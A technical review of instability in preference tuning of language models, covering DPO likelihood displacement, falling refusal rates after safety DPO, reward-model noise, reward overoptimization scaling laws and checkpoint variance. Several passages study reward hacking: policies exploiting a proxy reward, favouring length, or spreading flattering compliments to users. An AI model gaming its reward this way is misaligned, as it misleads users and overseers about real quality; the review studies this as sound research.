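The first row is benign, since the model still agrees with the statement. The other rows are partly catastrophic, and in all of them the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings. The similarity matters because training pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the vector that represents "No" minus the vector that represents "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. Tokens whose vectors align with the remainder gain probability, and "Yes" can be one of them.

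Razin and colleagues found the same failure in safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most such requests, and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO had to lower the probability of one of them. The loss fell, but on the training prompts Llama's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

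### The 3D-properties experiments

Yan and colleagues group the symptoms of DPO into three "3D-properties":

- Drastic drop in rejected response likelihood: the rejected response's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's.
- Degradation into response suppression: training gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.
- Dispersion effect on unseen responses: both responses become less likely, and responses outside the dataset become more likely.

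Yan and colleagues first demonstrated these properties in a toy model, a small neural network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses served as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, but over 2,000 epochs their probability fell and that of the unseen responses rose. A starting probability of 0.12 represented on-policy responses, which the policy itself would write, and 0.02 represented off-policy responses from another source. The effects were mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates the problem, because real DPO runs often last only one epoch.

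They then trained two Baichuan2 language models, 13B and 33B, on preference pairs for mathematics problems. For the on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight responses to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The 13B model was trained on the same pairs, so its "on-policy" data only approximate responses of its own. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on MATH, the source of the training problems, and on SuperCLUE-Math, a different test. It also shows the change in the chosen responses' log-probability per token.

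| Chosen / rejected responses | 13B: change for chosen | 13B: MATH | 13B: SuperCLUE | 33B: change for chosen | 33B: MATH | 33B: SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | - | 6.0 | 46.3 | - | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | -0.050 | 7.9 | 52.8 | -0.003 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Off-policy / on-policy | +0.051 | 4.8 | 47.9 | +0.158 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| On-policy / off-policy | +0.068 | 4.3 | 41.2 | +0.002 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
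| Off-policy / off-policy | +0.085 | 3.2 | 39.5 | +0.057 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

On-policy pairs gave the best results for the 13B model by a clear margin. The evidence is weaker for the 33B model, because all four datasets improved its MATH score by similar amounts, and fully off-policy data tied with on-policy data on SuperCLUE-Math. The rejected responses lost probability most slowly with on-policy pairs, which fits the theory. But changing the source of a response also changes its quality and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the response's starting probability.

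Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with training a reward model on the same pairs. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was steadier, which they attribute to its gradients being balanced between the two rewards. This explanation is incomplete, because DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its own implied reward, which is beta times the gain in log-probability. Their curves also show ordinary overfitting. In a second epoch of DPO on the mathematics pairs, the model ranked every training pair correctly and the loss became very small, but accuracy on held-out pairs improved far more slowly.

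### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

The Baichuan2 experiments complicate the case against likelihood displacement, because models improved despite a small fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses. That fall occurred only with on-policy pairs, which produced the best models. With off-policy chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones, the 33B model's chosen responses became considerably more likely, yet its SuperCLUE-Math score fell by 7.3 points.

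A later argument by Rafailov and colleagues, reported in *MaPPO* (2025), also gives a mathematical reason to expect some decline. For responses drawn at random from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability equals minus the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, measured over the reference policy's responses. KL divergence is positive whenever the two policies differ, so any change in the policy's behaviour lowers the average log-probability of these responses. This applies only approximately to chosen responses, because a judge selected them and they aren't a random sample.

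Razin and colleagues likewise note that DPO has often improved models' ability to follow instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. It is most dangerous when the range of acceptable responses is narrow, as with refusals. Developers can detect a fall in the log-probability of the chosen responses by recording it separately from that of the rejected ones, but they have to read new outputs to see what has replaced the chosen responses.

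### Remedies and their costs

The DPO loss contains nothing that keeps the chosen response likely in absolute terms. The most direct remedy adds a supervised loss on the chosen response:

L_total = -log sigmoid(m) - gamma × log p(chosen)

In the worked example, the DPO loss falls by 0.566 while -log p(chosen) rises by 10. With gamma above about 0.057, the total loss would rise, so training would no longer favour that change. Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates. However, the model also learns to imitate the chosen responses, including mediocre or mislabelled ones. A large gamma turns preference tuning back into supervised fine-tuning.

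Jian and colleagues build the supervised loss into a two-level method called stable preference optimization (SPO). The lower level finds weights that fit the supervised examples well, and the upper level applies DPO with a penalty for moving away from that fit. A further penalty applies when g_r is longer than g_c. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 35.4% after DPO was added and 49.3% with SPO instead. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. SPO also used a higher learning rate than DPO and continued the supervised training, so the two-level design may not explain the whole gain. SPO requires extra computation at every step.

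To reduce the excessive push on the rejected response, Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses a smaller beta for the rejected response's gain than for the chosen response's. With betas of 0.08 and 0.1, lowering both log-probabilities by 10 reduces the margin by 0.2, whereas ordinary DPO would leave it unchanged. On the 33B model, Flex-DPO scored 30.1% on MATH and 81.2% on SuperCLUE-Math, compared with 29.9% and 80.2% for DPO. These gains amount to about 4 and 11 questions, too few to show a reliable improvement. The rejected response's beta also needs tuning for each task. Poem-writing performance peaked at about 0.08 and declined below that, while 0.01 worked well for mathematics. Yan and colleagues suspect that a very small value makes DPO behave like supervised fine-tuning.

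Other methods also weaken this push. *MaPPO* does so using prior knowledge about the responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are already unlikely. These responses add little to the loss, but their gradients can remain disproportionately large and noisy.

Sampling new responses addresses the mismatch between the dataset and the policy's current outputs. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the starting model, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. A second round, with samples from the new policy, raised the win rate against the same baseline to 58.6%, although the second-round policy had also received more training. This method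 requires extra work to generate and score responses, and any errors in the reward model enter the data.

Fresh responses can also make displacement worse. The pairs that reduced Llama's refusal rate were on-policy, but most contained two refusals. Yan and colleagues removed problems whose sampled responses were uniformly good or bad, which left pairs with a clear difference in quality. Razin and colleagues obtained a similar contrast by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than the added supervised loss did, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

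## What makes reinforcement learning on a learned reward unstable?

In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses that the policy generates, which never happens in DPO. This requires a longer chain of estimates at every step, and an error in any of them changes the responses that the policy trains on next.

### Noise within one training step

Each step of PPO or GRPO samples responses at random from the policy, so a batch's average reward fluctuates even if the policy stays the same. If the rewards of single responses have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two batches of 16 typically differ by about 0.35. A policy whose true average reward rises by 0.01 per step needs about 70 steps to gain 0.7, twice that difference.

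The reward model then scores the responses. Unlike sampling noise, its errors do not average out, because a reward model with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score. If it overrates a confident tone, it does so in every batch, so a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

Next, the algorithm estimates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. PPO takes the expected reward from its value function. If the value function predicts 1.0, a response with a reward of 1.6 has an advantage of +0.6 and becomes more likely. If the value function wrongly predicts 2.0, the advantage is -0.4 and the same response becomes less likely. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead and, as Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient*, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two responses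 with rewards of 1.00 and 1.02, the advantages are -1 and +1, the same as if the rewards were 1 and 3. GRPO can therefore amplify differences that are much smaller than the reward model's error.

The advantage also doesn't identify which part of a response was good. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace much of the instability to this single score for the whole response. One false sentence can give a response a negative advantage, and the update then makes the accurate sentences less likely too. They argue that the final reward's variance passes into every token's advantage and that longer responses produce larger gradients. They assume that the value function predicts rewards poorly, which is most likely to be true early in training.

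PPO reuses each batch for several passes, so the later passes train on responses from a slightly outdated policy. Even with clipping, which Chen and colleagues set at 10%, a high learning rate can move the policy too far, because changing the weights for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

Even the KL penalty is usually an estimate. Calculating it exactly means summing over the whole vocabulary at each position, often more than 100,000 tokens, so most implementations use only the token that the policy sampled. If the policy gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gave it 0.6, the log-ratio is -0.18, although the true divergence cannot be negative. Zhang and Ba show that common estimates can also have the wrong gradient. The log-ratio has the right average value, but when it is a term in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it would not keep the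 policy close to the reference policy. GRPO's estimate gives the gradient of the divergence from the reference policy to the policy, instead of from the policy to the reference policy. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids both gradient problems.

### How errors build up between steps

Because the policy writes its own training data, a small error in one update can grow over the following steps.

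Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses end with an empty compliment to the user, which the reward model overrates, and that each step multiplies the odds of such an ending by 1.1. The share rises to about 10% after 25 steps, 54% after 50 and 93% after 75. The habit is hard to notice at first, but within a few dozen steps it appears in most responses, even though the reward model and the settings have not changed. Real updates are less regular, but they too can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, which is what causes this acceleration.

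This feedback can also correct mistakes, but only where the reward model is right. If an update makes the policy write something that the reward model scores badly, the next batch will contain examples of it and training will push the policy back.

### How far reward models disagree

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much a reward depends on chance in the reward model's training. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze its main network and then trained ten reward heads on top of it, all with the same data and settings. A reward head is the final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score.

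On four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every dataset. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large because a 2-point difference between two responses moves the preference predicted by the Bradley-Terry formula from 50% to 88%. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores also varied substantially across heads, so the variance was not just a constant offset between heads, which would cancel when two responses are compared.

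The reward models that Banerjee and colleagues describe as independently trained are heads on one shared, frozen network, so the experiment leaves out any disagreement that separate networks would add. However, some of the spread it does measure may be left over from the heads' random starting weights, because the heads trained together for only half an epoch.

One remedy is a variance-aware version of PPO, which multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward scores. The same increase in log-probability is therefore penalized four times as much at a variance of 4 as at a variance of 1, and the policy moves mainly towards responses whose scores are consistent. In a simulation with three possible responses and noisy rewards, ordinary optimization 39% of the time did worse than random choice, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method.

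They then trained 80 policies with each method in seven settings. For GPT-2, the ten heads supplied the training reward, and a separate, larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. In the other settings, a large language model gave a range of plausible scores for each text's aesthetic value. Training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

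| Policy model | Source of the reward | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward heads | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

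The average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods, so the benefit is that results vary less from run to run. For GPT-2, the standard deviation across runs fell from 0.28 to 0.11, with averages of 0.31 and 0.34. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in risk are significant, but the differences of 5 and 7 points are smaller than their standard errors with 80 runs per method. The Qwen results need extra caution because the listed learning rate, about 3 billionths, would hardly change a policy.

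Reward heads can agree and still be wrong. For example, ten heads trained on the same pairs can all overrate long responses, and this shared error would not show up in the variance of their scores.

### Why quality rises, peaks and falls

Overoptimization is hard to measure with human raters, because tracking true quality throughout a run takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

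The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For PPO, the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d × (a - b × log d), where d = sqrt(KL)

Here KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula peaks where log d = a/b - 1 and returns to zero when d is e, or about 2.7, times as large as at the peak. (It does not hold very close to the starting point.)

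Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gain peaked at step 1,000, the formula implies that it would fall to 98% of that peak by step 1,200, 61% by step 2,000 and zero by about step 2,700. Overoptimization in this form is a slow trend across many checkpoints, so it can't explain a large difference between two neighbouring checkpoints near the peak.

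Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy rewards then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but true quality still rises with the proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that explaining the fall in true quality requires a different kind of noise or another mechanism. A likely explanation is that the proxy's errors grow as the responses become less like its training data.

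More data and larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size ranked responses barely better than chance. Training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons helped, but training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

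Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, so it worked much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

Their experiments did not produce a clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

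sqrt(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the preference data no longer contain enough information to support further gains. A more exact form of their upper limit replaces log M with log(1 + 2pM), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful KL from 5.3 to 7.6 and the maximum gain by only about 20%.

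Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. This is good evidence that the limits on reward optimization persist with newer models, but Aouad and colleagues selected the best of N sampled responses or reweighted the reference policy's responses, and did not use reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 600 samples per prompt gives a KL of only about 5.4, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than this kind of selection.

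### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to the dataset's. The formula for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL.

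In DPO, the policy's implied reward takes the place of the proxy. DPO fits this reward to a limited set of pairs, and a pattern that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones may not hold elsewhere. For example, if the chosen responses are usually a little longer, the policy can lower its loss by favouring length in general, and then write responses longer than any judge would want. In the 2024 experiments, smaller models and models with a tighter KL limit relied more on length. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

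### Four measures of stability

S2T-RLHF (sentence-to-token RLHF), a method from Chen and colleagues, is meant to make PPO steadier by dividing a response's reward among its sentences and tokens. For each sentence, it runs up to three trials, each deleting a single word, and records how the reward changes. A bargaining formula converts these changes into a share for each sentence, and a small network divides each share among the sentence's tokens. PPO then multiplies the response's advantage by a bounded weight for each token.

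These weights are never negative, so they change the strength of each token's update but not its direction. The method therefore still cannot reinforce good sentences in a response with a negative advantage.

Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They evaluated the policy on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and defined four measures, with lower values counting as more stable:

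- Mean KL is the average divergence from the reference policy over a period of training.
- Objective change is the average absolute change in the PPO objective from one logged step to the next.
- Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores within an evaluation batch, averaged over time.
- Entropy variance is the variance over time of the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

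The table gives the results over three seeds. Values for mean KL and objective change are in thousandths.

| Measure | PPO, steps 0-1,000 | S2T-RLHF, steps 0-1,000 | PPO, steps 5,000-6,000 | S2T-RLHF, steps 5,000-6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 4.05 ± 2.48 | 4.18 ± 1.41 | 5.23 ± 1.39 | 8.37 ± 2.89 |
| Objective change | 11.3 ± 33.7 | 1.0 ± 13.0 | 11.1 ± 25.6 | 7.2 ± 13.6 |
| Reward variance | 0.11 ± 0.34 | 0.25 ± 0.37 | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.45 ± 0.42 |
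| Entropy variance | 3.12 ± 1.79 | 2.85 ± 1.75 | 2.95 ± 1.80 | 2.85 ± 1.91 |

Early in training, the objective changed about a tenth as much with S2T-RLHF as with ordinary PPO. In the later period it changed about two-thirds as much, while S2T-RLHF had a 60% higher mean KL and almost twice the reward variance. The paper's own measures of stability therefore give a mixed result.

The spreads are large compared with most of the gaps and difficult to interpret. The ± 13.0 for objective change cannot be the standard deviation across the three seeds, because three non-negative numbers with an average of 1.0 cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.7. Without the spread across seeds, the table does not show whether the early improvement would recur with new seeds.

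A policy that never changed would also look stable on these measures, since it would score zero on mean KL and close to zero on objective change and entropy variance. The measures therefore need to be read alongside a measure of quality. S2T-RLHF did well on quality with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, where its responses won 56.8% of comparisons with those of ordinary PPO and lost 29.8%, as judged by GPT-4o mini. Each training step took 81.5% longer than with ordinary PPO.

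In a test at a higher learning rate, ABC and SCAR, two methods that divide the reward directly among tokens, kept moving away from the reference policy while their training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. S2T-RLHF avoided this collapse. Chen and colleagues suggest that assigning credit too finely amplifies noise in the reward model, although they present the test as a single illustrative run.

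### A reference policy that moves

Another approach changes what the KL penalty compares the policy with. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference policy with an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights:

new reference weights = eta × old reference weights + (1 - eta) × policy weights

They recommend an eta of 0.99 with an update every 10 steps, so each update closes 1% of the gap between the reference model and the policy. If the policy stopped changing, the reference would take about 690 steps to close half the gap. The averaged weights serve only as the reference here, and using averaged weights as the final model is a separate technique.

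To find out when this arrangement is stable, Zhang and Ba assume that the gradient changes slowly and follow the gap between policy and reference along one direction in weight space:

next gap = (eta - s) × gap + learning rate × reward gradient

Here s is the product of the learning rate, beta and the curvature of the KL divergence in that direction. At eta = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the gap is multiplied by 0.49 at each step and settles smoothly. At s = 1.5 the multiplier is -0.51, so the gap swings back and forth as it settles. At s = 2.1 the multiplier is -1.11, so each swing is larger than the last. The gap settles only if s is less than 1 + eta.

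A fixed reference corresponds to eta = 1, which allows a slightly larger s, so a moving reference does not make the update itself more stable. With a fixed reference, the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward gradient, but a moving reference follows the policy and so lets it keep moving.

This freedom helped in tests with checkable answers. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, adding the moving reference to GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise KL estimate, which computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens, raised it further to 42.3%, about twice the gain from the moving reference. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.3% to 52.8%. The results tables don't include the spread across seeds.

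A learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the original model, whereas a checkable answer remains correct however far the policy has moved. A moving reference could therefore let a preference-tuned policy drift past its peak in quality, when a fixed reference would have stopped it before the peak. This is an inference from the overoptimization results, and Zhang and Ba did not test it. Developers who use a moving reference with a learned reward should also track the KL divergence from the original model.

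### Is DPO more stable?

DPO avoids the noise from sampled responses and advantage estimates, and a poor update cannot degrade its training data. It is stable in this sense, as Rafailov and colleagues claimed. It is also easier to set up and debug.

The resulting model is not necessarily more reliable. With both DPO and PPO, quality peaks and then declines, and the same formula describes both curves. DPO also lacks a safeguard that reinforcement learning has. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a reward model that could detect harmful responses would have given them low scores as soon as the policy began to produce them.

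Reinforcement learning isn't always erratic. In the tests at higher learning rates, ordinary PPO usually kept the policy close to the reference, and the collapses occurred in variants that divided the reward among tokens. But the quality of the final policy can vary a great deal between runs, as it did among the 80 GPT-2 policies.

Each of these experiments uses only one of the two methods, so they cannot show which varies less across checkpoints or across runs. A fair test would start both methods from the same model and preference pairs, repeat each with several seeds, and use the same judge to score checkpoints throughout training. Comparing them at a single KL value would not be enough, because different methods can reach the same KL with very different changes in behaviour. So far, the evidence supports the claim that DPO is simpler to optimize, but not that its checkpoints vary less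 in quality.

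## How much do checkpoints, repeated runs and repeated evaluations differ?

Repeating one part of training or evaluation while keeping the rest the same shows how much that part contributes to the differences between scores.

### The parts of a score

For checkpoints from a short stretch of training, an observed score is

score = q + run effect + checkpoint effect + evaluation noise

Here q is the recipe's true quality, the average score it would get over many seeds, many neighbouring checkpoints and an unlimited supply of test prompts. The run effect is how far one seed's run lies above or below that average. The checkpoint effect is how far one checkpoint lies above or below its neighbours in the same run. Suppose a recipe has a true win rate of 50%, the seed adds 1 point, the checkpoint subtracts 0.5 points and the evaluation adds 1.5 points by chance. The observed win rate is then 52%,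 although the checkpoint's long-run win rate is only 50.5%.

The stretch of training has to be short because quality also follows a trend, such as the slow rise and then fall seen in overoptimization. Over a long stretch, this trend would make the checkpoint effect look larger than it is.

Which parts count as error depends on the question. For a developer who wants to release one particular model, the relevant figure is its 50.5%, so only the evaluation noise is error. For a researcher comparing two training methods, the relevant figure is the 50%, so the run and checkpoint effects are also errors.

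If the parts are independent, their variances add. The table shows how to measure them. Each row also repeats everything in the rows above it.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the spread in scores contains |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts | Weights, prompts and responses | Judge noise |
| The sampled responses | Weights and prompts | The above, plus noise from sampling responses |
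| The test prompts | Weights | All evaluation noise |
| The checkpoint, among close neighbours | The training run | The above, plus checkpoint variance |
| The seed | Data, starting model and settings | The above, plus run-to-run variance |

Only the first row isolates a single source of variation, and the others need a subtraction. Suppose the standard deviation of the win rate is 1.0 point for one checkpoint across fresh sets of prompts, 1.5 points across neighbouring checkpoints, and 2.0 points across runs with different seeds. The variances are 1.00, 2.25 and 4.00. Checkpoint variance is therefore 2.25 - 1.00 = 1.25, a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and run-to-run variance is 4.00 - 2.25 = 1.75, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Attributing the full 2.0 points to the seed would overstate its effect by about half.

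### Why repeating the judge is not enough

Evaluation noise has its own parts. With n prompts, k responses per prompt and j verdicts per response, the variance of a win rate is

(V_prompt + V_response / k + V_verdict / (k × j)) / n

V_prompt measures how much the chance of winning varies between prompts, V_response how much it varies between responses to the same prompt, and V_verdict how much the judge's verdict varies on the same response.

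At a win rate of 50%, the variances due to prompts, sampled responses and judge verdicts add up to 0.25. Suppose they are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. With one response to each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2 and one verdict per response, the win rate has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Judging each response ten times reduces this only to 1.6 points. Sampling ten responses per prompt and judging each once reduces it to 1.2 points, and using four times as many prompts, with one response and one verdict each, reduces it to 0.9 points.

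In the same example, rerunning the judge on a fixed set of responses would show a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The total error can therefore be much larger than the spread between judge reruns. Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts helps, because prompts that are equally hard for both don't contribute to the difference in their scores.

### Why checkpoints with almost the same loss can score differently

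Supervised fine-tuning and DPO compute the loss on pre-written responses. The model assigns a probability to each token given the preceding text in the dataset. Even if it would have generated a different token at position 10, the calculation at position 11 still uses the one in the dataset, so one mistake never leads to another. When the model answers a real prompt, it generates each token from the prompt and its own previous output, so an early token affects everything after it.

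A tiny change in probability can change that choice. Suppose one checkpoint gives "Yes" a probability of 0.401 and "No" 0.399, and the next checkpoint reverses the two numbers. Each log-probability has changed by 0.005. If these were the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair, the DPO margin at beta = 0.1 would change by 0.001 and the loss by about 0.0005. But a model that always writes its most likely token now gives the opposite answer.

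Small differences also accumulate with length. Suppose two checkpoints, given the same text so far and the same random numbers, have a 0.1% chance of picking different next tokens. The chance that a 500-token answer diverges somewhere is then 1 - 0.999^500, or about 39%. It is about 10% for a 100-token answer and about 86% for a 2,000-token answer. In a real model, the probability varies from token to token and is concentrated where two continuations are almost equally likely.

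Most divergences do little harm because the two answers express the same idea in different words. Others matter a great deal, for example when one answer starts a calculation with the wrong step and then builds on it. Even if gains and losses are equally likely, the score on a particular test can move. 39% of 805 answers is about 317. If a third of those changed the judge's verdict, the win rate would typically shift by about 1.3 points, although neither checkpoint is better.

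If both checkpoints always choose the most likely next token, each would repeat its own answers on a second run, and that gap would reappear and look like a stable difference in quality. Only new prompts would show that the gap is specific to the test set, so the table above includes a change of prompts in the evaluation noise.

### The butterfly experiments

This account of checkpoint variation comes from *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023), which studied behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning that trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Behaviour cloning resembles supervised fine-tuning, but the policy learns to predict actions instead of tokens. Researchers already knew that an imitator's errors accumulate, but Block and colleagues found no earlier systematic study of how much rewards vary between nearby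 checkpoints.

Block and colleagues' main example is Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. The expert was a neural network trained to walk with 3 million steps of reinforcement learning. A second network learned to copy it from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 time steps each. They made the task as easy as they could. The simulation and the expert contained no randomness, the imitator was large enough to represent the expert, and there was plenty of data. The validation loss, which measures the error in single actions, fell smoothly, but the total reward over 1,000 steps of walking fluctuated widely, even between consecutive updates of the weights.

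They took a checkpoint that produced good walks and shifted its weights slightly in the directions of two minibatch gradients. The loss changed almost linearly across this neighbourhood, but the reward, averaged over 20 walks at each point, changed so irregularly that they describe its landscape as fractal.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. If each time step multiplies an error in the robot's position by 1.01, the error becomes 145 times as large after 500 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. If each step multiplies it by 0.99, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. The loss for single actions could be identical in the two cases, because it does not measure how the error changes in later steps.

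Block and colleagues then tried 278 variations of the training setup. The oscillations persisted with larger networks, different architectures and standard regularization. They persisted even when every step used fresh demonstrations, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause. Much larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced the oscillations but slowed training. Averaging the weights of successive steps also reduced them. All three remedies reduce the random part of the gradient, so Block and colleagues concluded that minibatch noise causes the oscillations and that the feedback loop amplifies it. They call this gradient variance amplification.

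Applying this explanation to preference tuning is an inference. Block and colleagues found the same effect in language generation, but they call that study preliminary, and their main experiments are on robots. A walking robot that falls over loses all its later reward, whereas a language model that picks an odd word can usually still finish a good answer.

Preference tuning also tends to use smaller updates than supervised fine-tuning. For example, *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate of 2 × 10^-5 for supervised fine-tuning and one fortieth of that, 5 × 10^-7, for DPO. Neighbouring DPO checkpoints are therefore likely to be closer in their weights than neighbouring supervised ones. Their scores may not be closer to the same degree, because a small change in the weights can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

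### Repeated runs of preference tuning

Two studies from 2026 give an idea of how much results vary between runs in pipelines that include DPO. Both use unusual tasks, so neither shows how much the win rate of an ordinary chat model would vary.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, models learned to answer multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. The training data mixed the two groups' answers, with each group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. The agreement score is the fraction of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, counting only questions on which it gives either group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's majority answer equally often.

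The experiments covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five training paths:

- supervised fine-tuning alone
- supervised fine-tuning, then DPO
- supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO
- supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO
- supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO

With three seeds, the root-mean-square spread in agreement was reportedly between 0.012 and 0.076. (A root-mean-square spread averages the squared deviations before taking the square root, so large deviations count for more.)

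The study counts a model as neutral if its agreement is between 0.4 and 0.6. If scores are normally distributed around 0.5, almost no runs would fall outside this band with the lowest standard deviation, 0.012, but about 19% would with the highest, 0.076. In that case, a single run could suggest a political preference that the recipe does not produce on average.

The range includes paths without DPO, so it can't be used to isolate DPO's contribution. The models also answered with only an option number. A close choice between two options can still go either way, but errors can't accumulate as they could over a long text. The spread could therefore be larger for long answers. It could also be smaller, because a judge may give two differently worded answers the same verdict.

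In the other study, *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes while processing the text. They used supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO. For DPO, they sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them on how well they preserved its meaning, details, names and numbers, and formed preference pairs from the scores. To test the result, they had a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction alone, and a judge graded the answers between 0 and 1.

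DPO reportedly improved the score by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a paired standard deviation of 0.010. This standard deviation is calculated from the difference between two matched scores for each seed, so effects common to both scores cancel out. The standard error of the average gain is 0.010 / sqrt(5), or about 0.0045, so chance differences between seeds cannot plausibly explain a gain this large.

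In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that one round of DPO raised the overall score by 0.050 to 0.092 across six combinations of models. If each gain has the same standard deviation of 0.010, the difference between two gains has a standard deviation of 0.014. A gain of 0.092 is then indistinguishable from one of 0.083, but probably larger than one of 0.050.

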